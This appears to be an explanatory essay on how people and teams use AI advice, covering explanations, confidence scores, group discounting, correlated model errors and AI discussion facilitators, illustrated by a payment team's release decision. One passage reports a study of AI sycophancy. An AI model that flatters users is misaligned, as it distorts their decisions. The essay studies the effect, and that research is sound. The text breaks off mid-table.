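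They then selected questions on which the AI was especially unsure, and showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI. With 122 test questions, that difference is far too small to show that people did better than the AI. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance. Again, the help worked mainly by getting people to accept correct answers.

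These participants weren't experts, and engineers know things about their own systems that an AI doesn't. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why people and an AI can make different mistakes. They may have different information, or they may process the same information differently. In one of the paper's experiments, people estimated house prices with advice from an AI. The AI had only a table of data, while the people could also see a photograph. Together they did better than either alone. The on-call engineer likewise knows things about the bank that the AI doesn't. If someone gives the AI the bank's logs, it will probably make fewer mistakes, but she will also have less to add.

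Riedl and Weidmann provide the best evidence that current ways of working with AI can do better than the formula suggests. They estimate that talking with GPT-4o turned a wrong answer into a right one on 29% of questions and a right answer into a wrong one on 8.6%. With the same starting accuracies, the formula with average rates would give only about 11% and 3%. One possible reason is that conversation can lead people to an answer that neither they nor the AI had at first, a possibility the formula excludes.

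In the older experiment that Riedl and Weidmann re-analysed, people who couldn't reply to the AI achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain they would have made by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's. If the payment team's AI recommends releasing, the engineers should therefore question it before they accept or reject its advice. For example, they could ask what happens if the bank takes the money and never replies.

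### Do explanations help?

A useful explanation would raise the hit rate (how often people follow the AI when it is right) without raising the false-alarm rate (how often they follow it when it is wrong). Many explanations make people follow the AI more often in both cases.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everybody saw GPT-4o's prediction. Three-quarters also saw its explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. Accuracy was about the same with and without explanations. People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation, and much of the increase seems to have come when its predictions were wrong.

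Other experiments had similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate use of the advice by 2 to 4 percentage points. But people corrected the AI's mistakes no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%). *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment with 301 people in which longer explanations made them more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling which were correct.

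Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps only if it lets people check the answer. For example, people can check an AI's claim that a maze has a way out by tracing a path it has drawn, but a list of the features that led to the claim is little use. Similarly, Amir and colleagues found that people recognised a correct route much more reliably than a correct move in a game.

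Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed this kind of checking. In all five cases where it did, people with AI beat both people alone and the AI alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so without the explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, so the pattern needs testing on new experiments.

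Some later results fit their theory. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked answers that an AI had extracted from documents. Those who saw the most relevant passages were faster than those who had the full document and about as accurate. Those who saw an AI's explanation were also fast, but they trusted it too much and made more mistakes. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a similar finding that links to sources help people reject a language model's wrong answers.

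Cohen, Feng and colleagues found in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) that the value of an explanation also depends on the task. They first gave 27 people visual puzzles that involved finding the missing panel of a pattern. People were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, their accuracy barely changed, at 48.8%, but they became more confident.

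Cohen and colleagues also tested 80 people on logic questions from the US law school entrance exam, chosen so that ChatGPT-5 got 60% right. People who saw only its answer scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its explanation scored 72.5%, higher than the AI itself. The group with explanations accepted more of its correct answers (89.2% versus 62.5%) and corrected more of its mistakes (47.5% versus 27.5%). A useful explanation should do both, but each group had only 20 people.

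Readers can check a written argument about a logic question step by step, which may be why it helped. But explanations by human experts were much less useful than ChatGPT-5's, and people scored 55.5% with them. Fok and Weld had classified expert explanations of such questions as not letting people check the answer. Their theory is hard to apply in advance because two explanations of the same kind of question can differ so much.

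The two meta-analyses differ on whether explanations help. The first found no significant effect, while the 2026 update found that people with AI advice outperformed people working alone by a larger margin in experiments where the AI explained its answer. That could be just because explanations make people follow a strong AI more often. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that the experiments with and without explanations differed in other ways.

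On the payment team, the AI might explain that the retry follows standard practice and handles delays correctly. This sounds reassuring but gives the engineers nothing to check. The AI would be more useful if it wrote a test in which the bank takes the money and doesn't reply, which the engineers could run before deciding. A test covers only the failures somebody has thought of, so the on-call engineer should help decide what it simulates.

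### Does it help to know how sure the AI is?

An AI's stated confidence can help people only if it tends to be lower when the AI is wrong. GPT-5-mini's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers in Xu and colleagues' study, which is one reason using human answers when the AI was unsure helped so little.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) explains that even calibrated confidence scores, which match how often the AI is right, can mislead someone who knows things the AI doesn't. Suppose the AI is 90% sure that each of 100 releases is safe, and 90 of them are. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated. But suppose the on-call engineer is worried about ten of these releases, and only five of those ten are safe. When she is worried, the AI is right only half the time, despite its 90% confidence. She would need to know how often the AI is right when it disagrees with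 her, and she can't learn that from a single confidence score.

People also don't always act on confidence scores. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that, in a question-answering task, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, showing the AI's probability for each possible answer made no significant difference on the visual puzzles. On the logic questions, people who saw these probabilities scored 47.0%, no better than those who saw only the AI's answer.

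On the visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's probabilities scored 60.5%, and the AI alone scored 60%. Cohen and colleagues calculated that using the AI's answer whenever its probabilities clearly favoured one option, and the person's answer otherwise, would have scored 69.5%. They worked this out after the experiment, so the rule needs a new test, but the result suggests that the probabilities contained useful information that people didn't use.

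Knowing the AI's overall accuracy can greatly improve people's decisions. In the hotel-review study, the tree was 6.6 points more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answers, but 6 points less accurate than people who also knew how accurate the AI was. The tree's accuracy was the same in both comparisons, so knowing the AI's accuracy must have improved people's decisions by almost 13 points. They still weren't told which answers were wrong, so they probably improved just by following the AI more often, as it was much better at the task than they were. If the AI had been worse than they were, following it more often could have done harm.

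### Learning when to trust the AI

People might judge advice better if they found out afterwards whether it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis and found that only ten included any such feedback.

People given explanations but no feedback performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of people or AI alone. Those given both performed 0.30 better, although this figure is uncertain (95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). Feedback may let people learn which explanations go with good advice. But none of the experiments compared people with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Marusich and colleagues gave feedback after every decision, and their explanations still didn't improve accuracy. Each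 person made only 20 decisions after a short practice, which may be too few to learn from.

Engineers work with the same AI for months, so they have more chance to learn. To measure its own hit and false-alarm rates, the payment team would have to write down its judgement before seeing the AI's, and later record which was right. This would take a while, because the AI would correctly contradict the team only about 17 times in 100 releases. Even then, if the team's true hit rate was 34%, its estimate from 17 cases could easily be anywhere from 12% to 56%. The team could collect cases faster by judging old changes whose results are already known, as long as the engineers judging them don't remember what happened.

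## What changes when a whole team receives the advice?

Most of the hit rates and false-alarm rates above come from people who decided alone. On the payment team, four people read the same recommendation, and they may have talked to each other before it arrives. This affects how much weight they give the advice and how much their separate opinions are worth once they have all read it.

### Pairs give advice less weight than individuals do

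Psychologists measure the influence of advice on a numerical estimate by how far the estimate moves towards the advice. Suppose the payment team estimates that the retry feature will take 20 days, the AI estimates 30, and the team settles on 22. The team has moved two of the ten days towards the AI's estimate, so the weight of the advice is 20%.

Minson and Mueller (2012), in *The Cost of Collaboration*, used this measure to compare individuals with pairs. Participants estimated percentages, such as the share of households with pets, then saw someone else's estimates and could revise their own. Individuals gave the advice an average weight of 32%, and pairs gave it only 20%. The pairs were more confident than individuals in their first estimates, but no more accurate. The pairs would have done significantly better if they had given the advice as much weight as individuals did.

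*Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2019) describes a dispute over whether the pairs had made a mistake. The same researchers had argued in 2013 that pairs should give advice less weight than individuals should. An individual should give an equally knowledgeable advisor's opinion half the weight, but a pair should give it a third, because it is one of three opinions. By this standard, individuals and pairs underweighted advice to a similar extent.

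Minson and Mueller replied that the argument works only if the two members of a pair have independent opinions. Their pairs started talking before anyone wrote down an estimate, and the joint estimates were less accurate than the average of two estimates made separately. Minson and Mueller calculated that the pairs should have given an individual's advice about as much weight as their own estimate, just as individuals should.

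Schultze and colleagues ran three studies with 303 pairs and 194 individuals. Individuals gave the advice a weight of 36%, 29% and 31%, compared with 23%, 18% and 22% for pairs. The pairs' weights were about two-thirds of the individuals', as the headcount argument predicts.

But the pairs didn't adjust this discount to their actual accuracy. On the percentage questions, individuals missed the right answer by an average of 16.2 points. Pairs who started talking immediately missed by 15.3, and pairs whose members first wrote down their own estimates missed by 14.2. Both kinds of pair gave the advice about the same weight, although the less accurate pairs had more to gain from it. People seem to assume that two people judge better than one, without noticing when both are thinking the same thing.

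Schultze and colleagues suggest a formula for larger groups:

weight in a group of n = 1/(n + 1) × (weight for an individual / 0.5)

By the formula, if an individual would give the AI's estimate a weight of 30%, a team of four would give it 12%, moving the team's estimate from 20 days to 21.2 instead of 22. However, the researchers tested the formula only on pairs. The advice came from people rather than an AI, and participants couldn't ask the advisor questions.

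Some discounting makes sense for yes-or-no decisions too. Suppose three engineers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated. All three are right on 34.3% of decisions (0.7³) and exactly two are right on another 44.1% (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. An AI that is right 75% of the time is better than each engineer but worse than their majority vote.

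A team needs to judge the AI's advice better than a single engineer does to gain from it. The advice helps one engineer if the hit rate (how often they accept correct advice) divided by the false-alarm rate (how often they accept wrong advice) is above 0.78, so an engineer could accept wrong advice slightly more often than correct advice and still gain. For the team, the ratio must be above 1.21, so it has to accept correct advice more often than wrong advice. At the average hit and false-alarm rates, the AI would raise one engineer's accuracy by 4.2 percentage points and the team's by 1.6.

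### Groups that followed the AI more

Groups followed an AI advisor's advice more often than individuals did in an experiment by Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), reported in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* They asked 93 individuals and 92 groups to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. All participants saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial program that several US states have used for this purpose. Each group of two or three discussed every case by text chat until they agreed.

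Groups gave the same answer as the AI in 73% of cases, compared with 60% for individuals. They followed it more often when it was right (76% versus 63%) and when it was wrong (68% versus 53%). Groups were accurate in 57.8% of cases and individuals in 55.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI was right on only 57% of the cases in the pool, so following it more often couldn't have changed accuracy much.

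This doesn't fit the finding that groups discount advice, but the procedures differed. In the earlier studies, pairs received advice after settling on an estimate. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, the AI's prediction was the first message in the chat, before anyone had given an opinion. Some groups opened their discussion by agreeing or disagreeing with it. Others used it to end an argument, as when one participant wrote "let's just go with the machine".

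Tie-breaking of this kind could account for most of the result. Suppose that each person would side with the AI 60% of the time when deciding alone, and that people decide independently. A group of three that votes would then side with the AI 65% of the time. A pair that adopts the AI's answer whenever its members disagree would do so 84% of the time. There were 49 groups of three and 43 pairs, so the average would be 74%, almost the same as the 73% that Chiang and colleagues found. The same calculation gives 77% when the AI was right and 65% when it was wrong, also close to the actual figures.

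Chiang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and others may fit equally well. If it is right, a group can follow an AI more often than its members would alone, even if none of them trusts the AI more than they would alone. If the payment team is split two against two on Thursday and somebody says "well, the AI thinks it's fine", the AI's advice in effect breaks the tie.

The groups sometimes overruled the AI, and when they were right to do so, they were more confident than individuals who did the same. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups overrule an AI when at least one member strongly disagrees with it. Their participants were strangers with no expertise, and people working without the AI in a pilot study did no better than guessing. Engineers who know their own system would probably have strong opinions more often.

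### Better individuals, worse team

If everyone on a team consults the same AI, each member can become more accurate while the team becomes less accurate. The three engineers who are each right 70% of the time reach 78.4% by voting. If they all start copying an AI that is right 75% of the time, each gains five percentage points. But they then always agree, so voting adds nothing, and the team's accuracy falls to 75%.

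Statisticians have a formula for how many independent opinions a group of similar ones is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of people and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between two people's errors. If each person's errors have variance σ², the average of n people's estimates has error variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, while the average of m independent people's estimates has error variance σ²/m. The effective number is the m that makes these two variances equal, and solving for it gives the formula.

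Four engineers whose errors have a correlation of .2 are equivalent to 2.5 independent judges. If reading the same advice raises the correlation to .7, they are equivalent to 1.3. Suppose each engineer's estimate of a project's length typically misses by five days. The average of four estimates would typically miss by 2.5 days if their errors were independent, 3.2 days at a correlation of .2, and 4.4 days at .7. Hiring more engineers would hardly help, because a team can never be equivalent to more independent judges than 1 divided by the correlation, which is 1.4 when the correlation is .7.

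How much damage this does depends on how closely people follow the advice. The table shows what happens if the three engineers each consult the AI privately and then vote, assuming that their own errors are independent of each other's and of the AI's.

| How the engineers use the AI | Each engineer | Majority vote | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 70.0% | 78.4% | 3.0 |
| With the average hit and false-alarm rates | 74.2% | 82.1% | 2.7 |
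| They always copy it | 75.0% | 75.0% | 1.0 |

When engineers follow the AI's advice at average rates, their errors become only slightly more alike, and the gain in individual accuracy more than makes up for this. The danger is that they will follow the AI more closely as they get used to it. Each engineer's accuracy would then rise slightly, from 74.2% to 75%, while the team's would fall by seven points. A manager who looked only at individual accuracy would miss the team's decline.

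*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that people's choices became more alike after they consulted an AI, even though the AI's sycophancy should have driven them apart. The AI may have given useful information to people who had started with different beliefs, and they may also have expected flattery and allowed for it. People who seldom used AI outside the experiment converged less. Convergence does harm only when people converge on the same mistakes, since they also become more alike when they all move from wrong answers to the right one.

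Hearing other people's views sometimes improves a group's judgement and sometimes doesn't. In a 2011 experiment that Berger and colleagues cite as a warning about herding, Lorenz and colleagues let participants see each other's estimates. The estimates became more alike, but the group got no closer to the truth. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes more encouraging studies. In one, one-minute discussions in small groups produced better combined judgements than people had made independently. In another, seeing others' opinions made people more accurate on politically divisive questions.

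The difference may arise because discussion lets people exchange reasons, while a list of estimates shows only others' conclusions. If so, the payment team would lose less independence by reading and debating the AI's evidence than by seeing only its verdict.

### Would it help to use different models?

A team could try to keep its opinions independent by having each engineer consult a different company's AI. How much this helps depends on how many mistakes the models share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured this for 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, most with ten options and answered by 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with an expected 13%. Models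 from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but models from different companies also shared them more often than expected by chance.

More recent tests had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models all failed on six of 46 science questions, and that models from different companies often gave the same wrong answer with confidence. With so few questions, some of that overlap could be due to chance.

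In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of .39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most 2.6.

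The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best model alone was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous answer would almost never have been wrong. Some questions are hard for every model, but this explained at most a third of the panel's shortfall.

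Human judges were more varied. The same formula gave them an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8 on the three sets of questions. But this comparison favours people, because Kohli counted an answer as right if it was the most common one among 100 human judges. If the models shared a different but defensible reading of a sentence, they would all be wrong by this standard. The benchmark on Colombian law has less of this problem, and the models tested on it also failed together.

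For an engineering team, this means approval from two AI reviewers is weaker evidence than it seems. At the correlation Kohli found, two models count as 1.4 independent reviewers. A second model may still be worth its small cost, but it doesn't replace what the on-call engineer knows.

### When several AIs agree

People who consult several AIs have to decide what it means when the AIs agree or disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, worked out what to expect from ideal advisors, which are all equally accurate and make unrelated errors. Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority of such advisors becomes more reliable as their number grows, provided each is right more than half the time. But a larger panel is more likely to be divided. If 20 advisors are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than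 99.999% of the time, but at least two advisors dissent in 61% of cases. A few dissenting votes in a large panel are therefore normal and don't mean that the majority is wrong.

The reliability of a majority opinion depends on its margin. If 14 advisors are each right 70% of the time and split eight to six, the majority is right 84.5% of the time, the same as when two such advisors agree. A two-to-one split among three advisors, or a three-to-two split among five, is therefore no more reliable than one advisor's opinion. A unanimous panel of three would be right 93% of the time.

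Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people respond to such panels, with 348 participants in Japan. In the main study, 260 people each made 50 yes-or-no predictions on one of three questions: whether somebody earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to see their partner again. They gave their own answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. The AIs were simple statistical models, each right on exactly 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

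People who consulted three AIs were more accurate than those who consulted one in predicting income (73.7% versus 70.6%) and dating (about 68% versus 64%), but not significantly so in predicting crime. People who consulted five AIs were not significantly more accurate than those who consulted one on any of the tasks.

The following table shows the hit and false-alarm rates for people with three AIs, treating the majority's answer as the advice.

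| Task | Hit rate, all three agree | False-alarm rate, all three agree | Hit rate, two against one | False-alarm rate, two against one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

When the AIs were unanimous, people followed them much more often but were no better at telling good advice from bad. In the income prediction task, people who had the right answer gave it up in 79% of cases where all three AIs were wrong. In the other two tasks, people accepted unanimous advice at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

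Tsuchiya and Baba describe this as partly conformity, or going along with a majority because it is a majority. Some participants did say they felt they had to follow the AIs, but on average people reported little pressure (between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6), and those who saw one AI reported about as much as those who saw three or five. Paying more attention to a unanimous panel was also sensible, since unanimous advice was more often correct. After seeing it, people became more accurate on two of the tasks and no less accurate on the third. Most of them may simply have treated agreement as evidence, though they risk overestimating its strength when the AIs share the same blind spots.

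One dissenting AI made people more cautious. People who disagreed with five AIs about a defendant switched to the AIs' answer 67% of the time when the panel was unanimous, but only 38% of the time when one AI dissented. For predictions about dating, the rate fell from 65% to 42%. When the AIs split three to two, the advice didn't make people more accurate. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, but a simpler explanation is that such a close vote contains little information. Giving the AIs human names, faces and a chatty style had no significant effect on accuracy.

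A second opinion can also lead people to reject good advice. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), 428 people judged whether film reviews were positive, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of 20. Some also saw another person's judgement of each review. Those people followed the AI less often, whether it was wrong or right, and their overall accuracy didn't change significantly. A further experiment with 516 people had much the same result, whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or from another AI.

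In a third experiment, people could choose whether to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked followed wrong advice less often without rejecting more correct advice, but only if the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. Because they chose to ask, they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, it seems more useful for the payment team to ask for a second opinion when someone has a doubt than to run three AI reviewers on every change.

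### Who should answer first?

It seems sensible for each engineer to write down a view before reading the advice, because people's opinions become more alike after they read the same advice. The experiments partly support this. When Schultze and colleagues combined their three studies, pairs who wrote down their own estimates before talking were more accurate than pairs who didn't, but only by about one percentage point and not on every type of question. Those pairs were also writing before a discussion, which isn't quite the same as writing before an AI gives its answer.

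The pairs discounted advice while the groups followed COMPAS, which suggests that the order matters for AI advice too. But the experiments also differed in their tasks, advisors and measures of influence, and none of them varied when groups saw an AI's answer. The hybrid confirmation tree keeps the first judgements independent, but much of its gain over ordinary advice came from siding with the AI more often.

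Studies of individuals suggest that answering before seeing advice can make people more likely to reject good advice. Lu and colleagues describe research on "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by asking for their own answer first. With these methods, people accept fewer wrong recommendations but can also reject more correct ones. People tend to stick with an answer once they have committed to it. Even the individuals in the studies by Schultze and colleagues, who had less reason than pairs to discount advice, gave it a weight of only about 30%.

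Answering first also doesn't guarantee that people will stand by a correct answer, so the team still has to use the information that written answers preserve. All of Tsuchiya and Baba's participants answered before they saw any advice, including those who gave up 79% of their correct answers about income when three AIs contradicted them.

Whether engineers should commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice depends on what they know. If the AI is far more accurate and has seen everything they have, committing first may just make them more stubborn. Recording their views first matters more when one of them knows something the AI doesn't, as the on-call engineer does, because a confident recommendation can make her view seem unnecessary.

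After writing down their own answers, team members can either discuss them first or look at the AI's answer first. In the example with three engineers, voting and then considering the AI's advice together gives an accuracy of 80.0%, while considering it separately and then voting gives 82.1%, if the hit and false-alarm rates are the same. When the engineers consider the advice separately, one who wrongly rejects the AI's correction can be outvoted by two who accept it. Groups may also discount advice more once they have reached a joint answer. No experiment described here has compared the two orders, so this is a reason to try looking at the advice before discussion, not proof that it works better.

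On Thursday, each member of the payment team could take a minute to write "release" or "hold" and one reason, without seeing the others' notes. They would then read the AI's recommendation and privately note whether they had changed their minds before discussing it. If all four end up in favour of releasing, the notes will show whether they reached that view separately or three of them switched from "hold" after reading the recommendation. If three switched, the team should start with their reasons for holding.

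## Does an AI help more by guiding the discussion than by recommending an answer?

Asking engineers to write down their reasons helps only if the team then combines those reasons. An AI facilitator might help the team do this by guiding the discussion. Several researchers have tested the idea with hidden-profile tasks, like the art-theft puzzle, in which members have to pool what each knows privately.

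### Three private reasons to wait

Suppose the author, the reviewer and the on-call engineer decide whether to go ahead with Thursday's release without the team lead. All three know two reasons to release. The tests pass, and the shop loses a sale whenever a payment fails. Each also knows one reason to wait that the others don't. The author has heard that the bank will update its system on Saturday. The reviewer knows that the alarm for duplicate charges is off until Monday. The on-call engineer knows that the bank sometimes takes a customer's money and then fails to reply.

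Each engineer sees the same two reasons to release and a different reason to wait. If all five reasons count equally, each engineer favours releasing, even though together they have three reasons to wait and only two to release. They would vote unanimously for the wrong choice, so they have to discuss their reasons first.

Discussion tends to favour what everybody already knows. Suppose each of three engineers has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all three know will come up 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), but a fact that only one knows will come up 40% of the time. If each engineer knows one fact that the others don't, all three facts will come up in only 6% of discussions (0.4³). If a facilitator raised each engineer's chance of mentioning a fact from 40% to 70%, all three would still come up in only 34% of discussions (0.7³).

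If only two of the private reasons come up, the engineer who kept quiet knows all three and has to persuade the other two engineers, who see a tie.

According to *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, people in groups are also more likely to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) write in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* that people trust a fact more when someone else can confirm it, which isn't possible for a fact only one person knows. Teams often compare their preferences and look for a majority instead of going through what each person knows.

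### A facilitator that didn't know the answer

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three strangers a hidden profile to solve by text chat. Each group had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Every candidate had ten ratings, for qualities such as teaching and funding, and each rating was average, good or exceptional. For each candidate, all three members saw the same four ratings, and each member saw two more that the others did not.

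Participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the largest number of exceptional ratings. Candidate A had four, and B and C had three each. If each member had gone only by their own information, one would have picked A, another B and the third C. After at least five minutes of discussion they voted separately, and they earned a bonus if all three chose the right candidate.

A third of the groups had no AI. In another third, each member had a facilitator whose messages only that member could see. In the rest, all members shared one facilitator. After new messages, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored from 0 to 100 how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for a different candidate. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote that message, in fewer than 75 words. It hadn't seen the candidates' ratings and used only what people said in the chat.

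Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) voted unanimously for the right candidate. With private facilitators, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), and the result was the same with a shared facilitator. If facilitation had no effect, a difference this large between groups with and without AI would arise less than 1% of the time.

However, the AI had two advantages that it wouldn't have on an engineering team. First, its instructions listed the topics on which people had private information. For example, the shared facilitator was told that one member had information about teaching and mentorship. An AI in the payment team's channel might not be told that the on-call engineer has information about the bank.

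Second, the instructions included an example summary that counted how many exceptional ratings people had mentioned for each candidate. The winner was also chosen by this count, so once enough ratings were in the chat, the summary came close to a recommendation. A similar count wouldn't settle whether an engineering team should release, because the reasons for and against differ in importance.

### More insight or more agreement?

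The number of messages and the inequality in how many words each member wrote were similar with and without AI, so the facilitator didn't help by getting quiet people to talk. The participants already shared the talking fairly evenly, so there may have been little to correct.

What did change was how often groups agreed. Córdova and colleagues report the change in unanimous votes as odds ratios, from which we can work out the number of groups:

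| Final vote | No AI | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| All three wrong, on the same candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Half the groups without AI were unanimous, compared with about four in five of those with it. Among unanimous groups, accuracy was similar, at 65% without AI, 70% with private facilitators and 68% with a shared one. Because a split group counted as wrong even if two of its three members had chosen A, part of the improvement may have come from groups agreeing more often rather than judging better.

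How much of the 24-percentage-point gain would remain under majority-vote scoring depends on how the split groups were leaning. If majorities in those groups favoured A as often as unanimous groups chose A, the gain would shrink to between three and five points. If the split groups without AI rarely had a majority for A, most of the gain would remain.

Most of the extra agreement was on the right candidate, though. With private facilitators, 14 more groups were unanimous than without AI, and 11 more were unanimously right. If these 14 had chosen a candidate at random, we would expect only about five to be right.

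Córdova and colleagues also counted how many members of each group had enough information by the end to see that A was best. We can use these counts to estimate how much of the gain came from sharing more information. If the groups with AI had used what they knew only as well as the groups without AI did, about 15 of the 46 groups with private facilitators would have been right, and 16 or 17 of the 46 with a shared one. In fact, 26 were right in each case, so most of the gain seems to have come from how groups turned information into a vote. This estimate is rough because some of the categories behind it contain only a few groups.

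The two kinds of facilitator also had different effects on what information groups discussed. Groups with a shared facilitator brought up an average of 2.3 of the six private ratings for candidate A, compared with 1.7 for groups without AI. Groups with private facilitators averaged 1.9, and their difference from groups without AI could be due to chance, but they repeated commonly known ratings about half as often as those groups. Since the two kinds of facilitator did equally well, bringing out more private ratings doesn't seem to have been essential.

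The AI's summaries may have helped a member who had worked out the answer to convince the other two. With private facilitators, 15 of the 26 right decisions came from groups in which at most one member could have known that A was best. But the bonus also gave people a reason to agree, and a group could have chosen A only because one member argued for it confidently. Every group with AI had access to all three kinds of message, so the experiment can't show which kind helped.

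Agreement has some value because a team that can't agree has to ask someone else to decide. But more groups were also unanimously wrong with AI than without it. If all three engineers agree to release, nobody will insist on checking the alarm.

### Two studies in which facilitation didn't improve decisions

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* found no such gain with twice as many groups. Its 281 groups of five had ten minutes to choose a city for a sporting event. Some had no help, some saw a message reminding them to share what they knew, and others had a facilitator, either another participant or GPT-4o. The AI wrote to the group every 90 seconds, and whenever someone addressed it, to encourage people to contribute and to keep track of pros and cons.

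The AI got people to share more. Groups with the AI mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with the AI, compared with 39% of those without help. But 23% of the groups with the AI chose the best city, compared with 31% of those without help. That difference could be due to chance, but with 70 groups in each condition, the result is hard to reconcile with a true gain of 24 points like the one in the other experiment.

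In 63% of the groups with AI, the facts that people mentioned favoured the best city, yet most of these groups must have chosen a different one. All five members had initially preferred the same wrong city, and the strength of the case for that city predicted their choice almost twice as well as the strength of the case for the best one. The groups seem to have kept defending their first impression.

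Several differences could explain why one experiment found a gain and the other didn't. GPT-5 is a stronger model than GPT-4o, and it intervened when it judged that a message would help instead of at fixed times. It also argued for alternatives. The level of agreement within groups may matter too. In 254 of the 281 groups choosing a city, all members reported the same group decision, so an AI that mainly helped people agree could hardly have improved the score.

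The two tasks also differed in the members' first preferences. In the hiring task, one member of each group favoured the right candidate from the start, and the other two disagreed with each other. In the city task, no member favoured the right answer at first. The three engineers' problem is closer to the city task, the less encouraging of the two experiments, because each engineer would choose to release based only on what they individually know.

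A Taiwanese master's thesis, *The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making* (Hsu, 2026), suggests that an AI can even make groups less accurate by asking for information. Groups of three worked on a hidden profile task on the messaging app LINE. Each group's AI either asked for information, pulled together what people had said, did both or stayed out of the discussion. Groups whose AI stayed out were the most accurate.

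When the AI only prompted people for information, they revealed more private facts but had more to keep track of, felt less in control and made worse decisions. When it only pulled information together, people liked it but didn't share enough. Doing both partly offset the drawbacks of the prompting. This fits the idea that collecting facts and using them are separate problems, but it conflicts with GPT-5's better results, since GPT-5 also did both.

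An AI can also say less and still be useful. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of instructing a Gemini model that guided groups of three. In the first, researchers wrote separate instructions for a policy discussion, a negotiation and a choice between charities. In the second, a model derived one set of rules from 432 earlier conversations.

With the learned rules, the facilitator wrote 29% fewer words. People reported less friction and felt more comfortable speaking, and groups were about as productive. But Liu and colleagues tested the second version later, on new groups, so the participants may have differed. Every group had a facilitator, and the tasks had no right answer, so the study shows only that a facilitator can be less intrusive.

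### An AI that recommends a candidate

Zercher and colleagues gave 81 student teams in Germany a hidden profile in which they had to choose one of four pilots for an airline. The teams talked face to face, and some also used a laptop to consult Alex, a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 that recommended an answer. In some of these teams, Alex had all the facts that the members held between them. In others, it had only one person's share of the facts and replaced that person, so it worked with two people instead of three.

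Teams without AI chose the best pilot 28% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. Teams with the AI, Alex, did so 68% of the time when it had all the information and 29% of the time when it had only its own share.

| Experiment | Role of the AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
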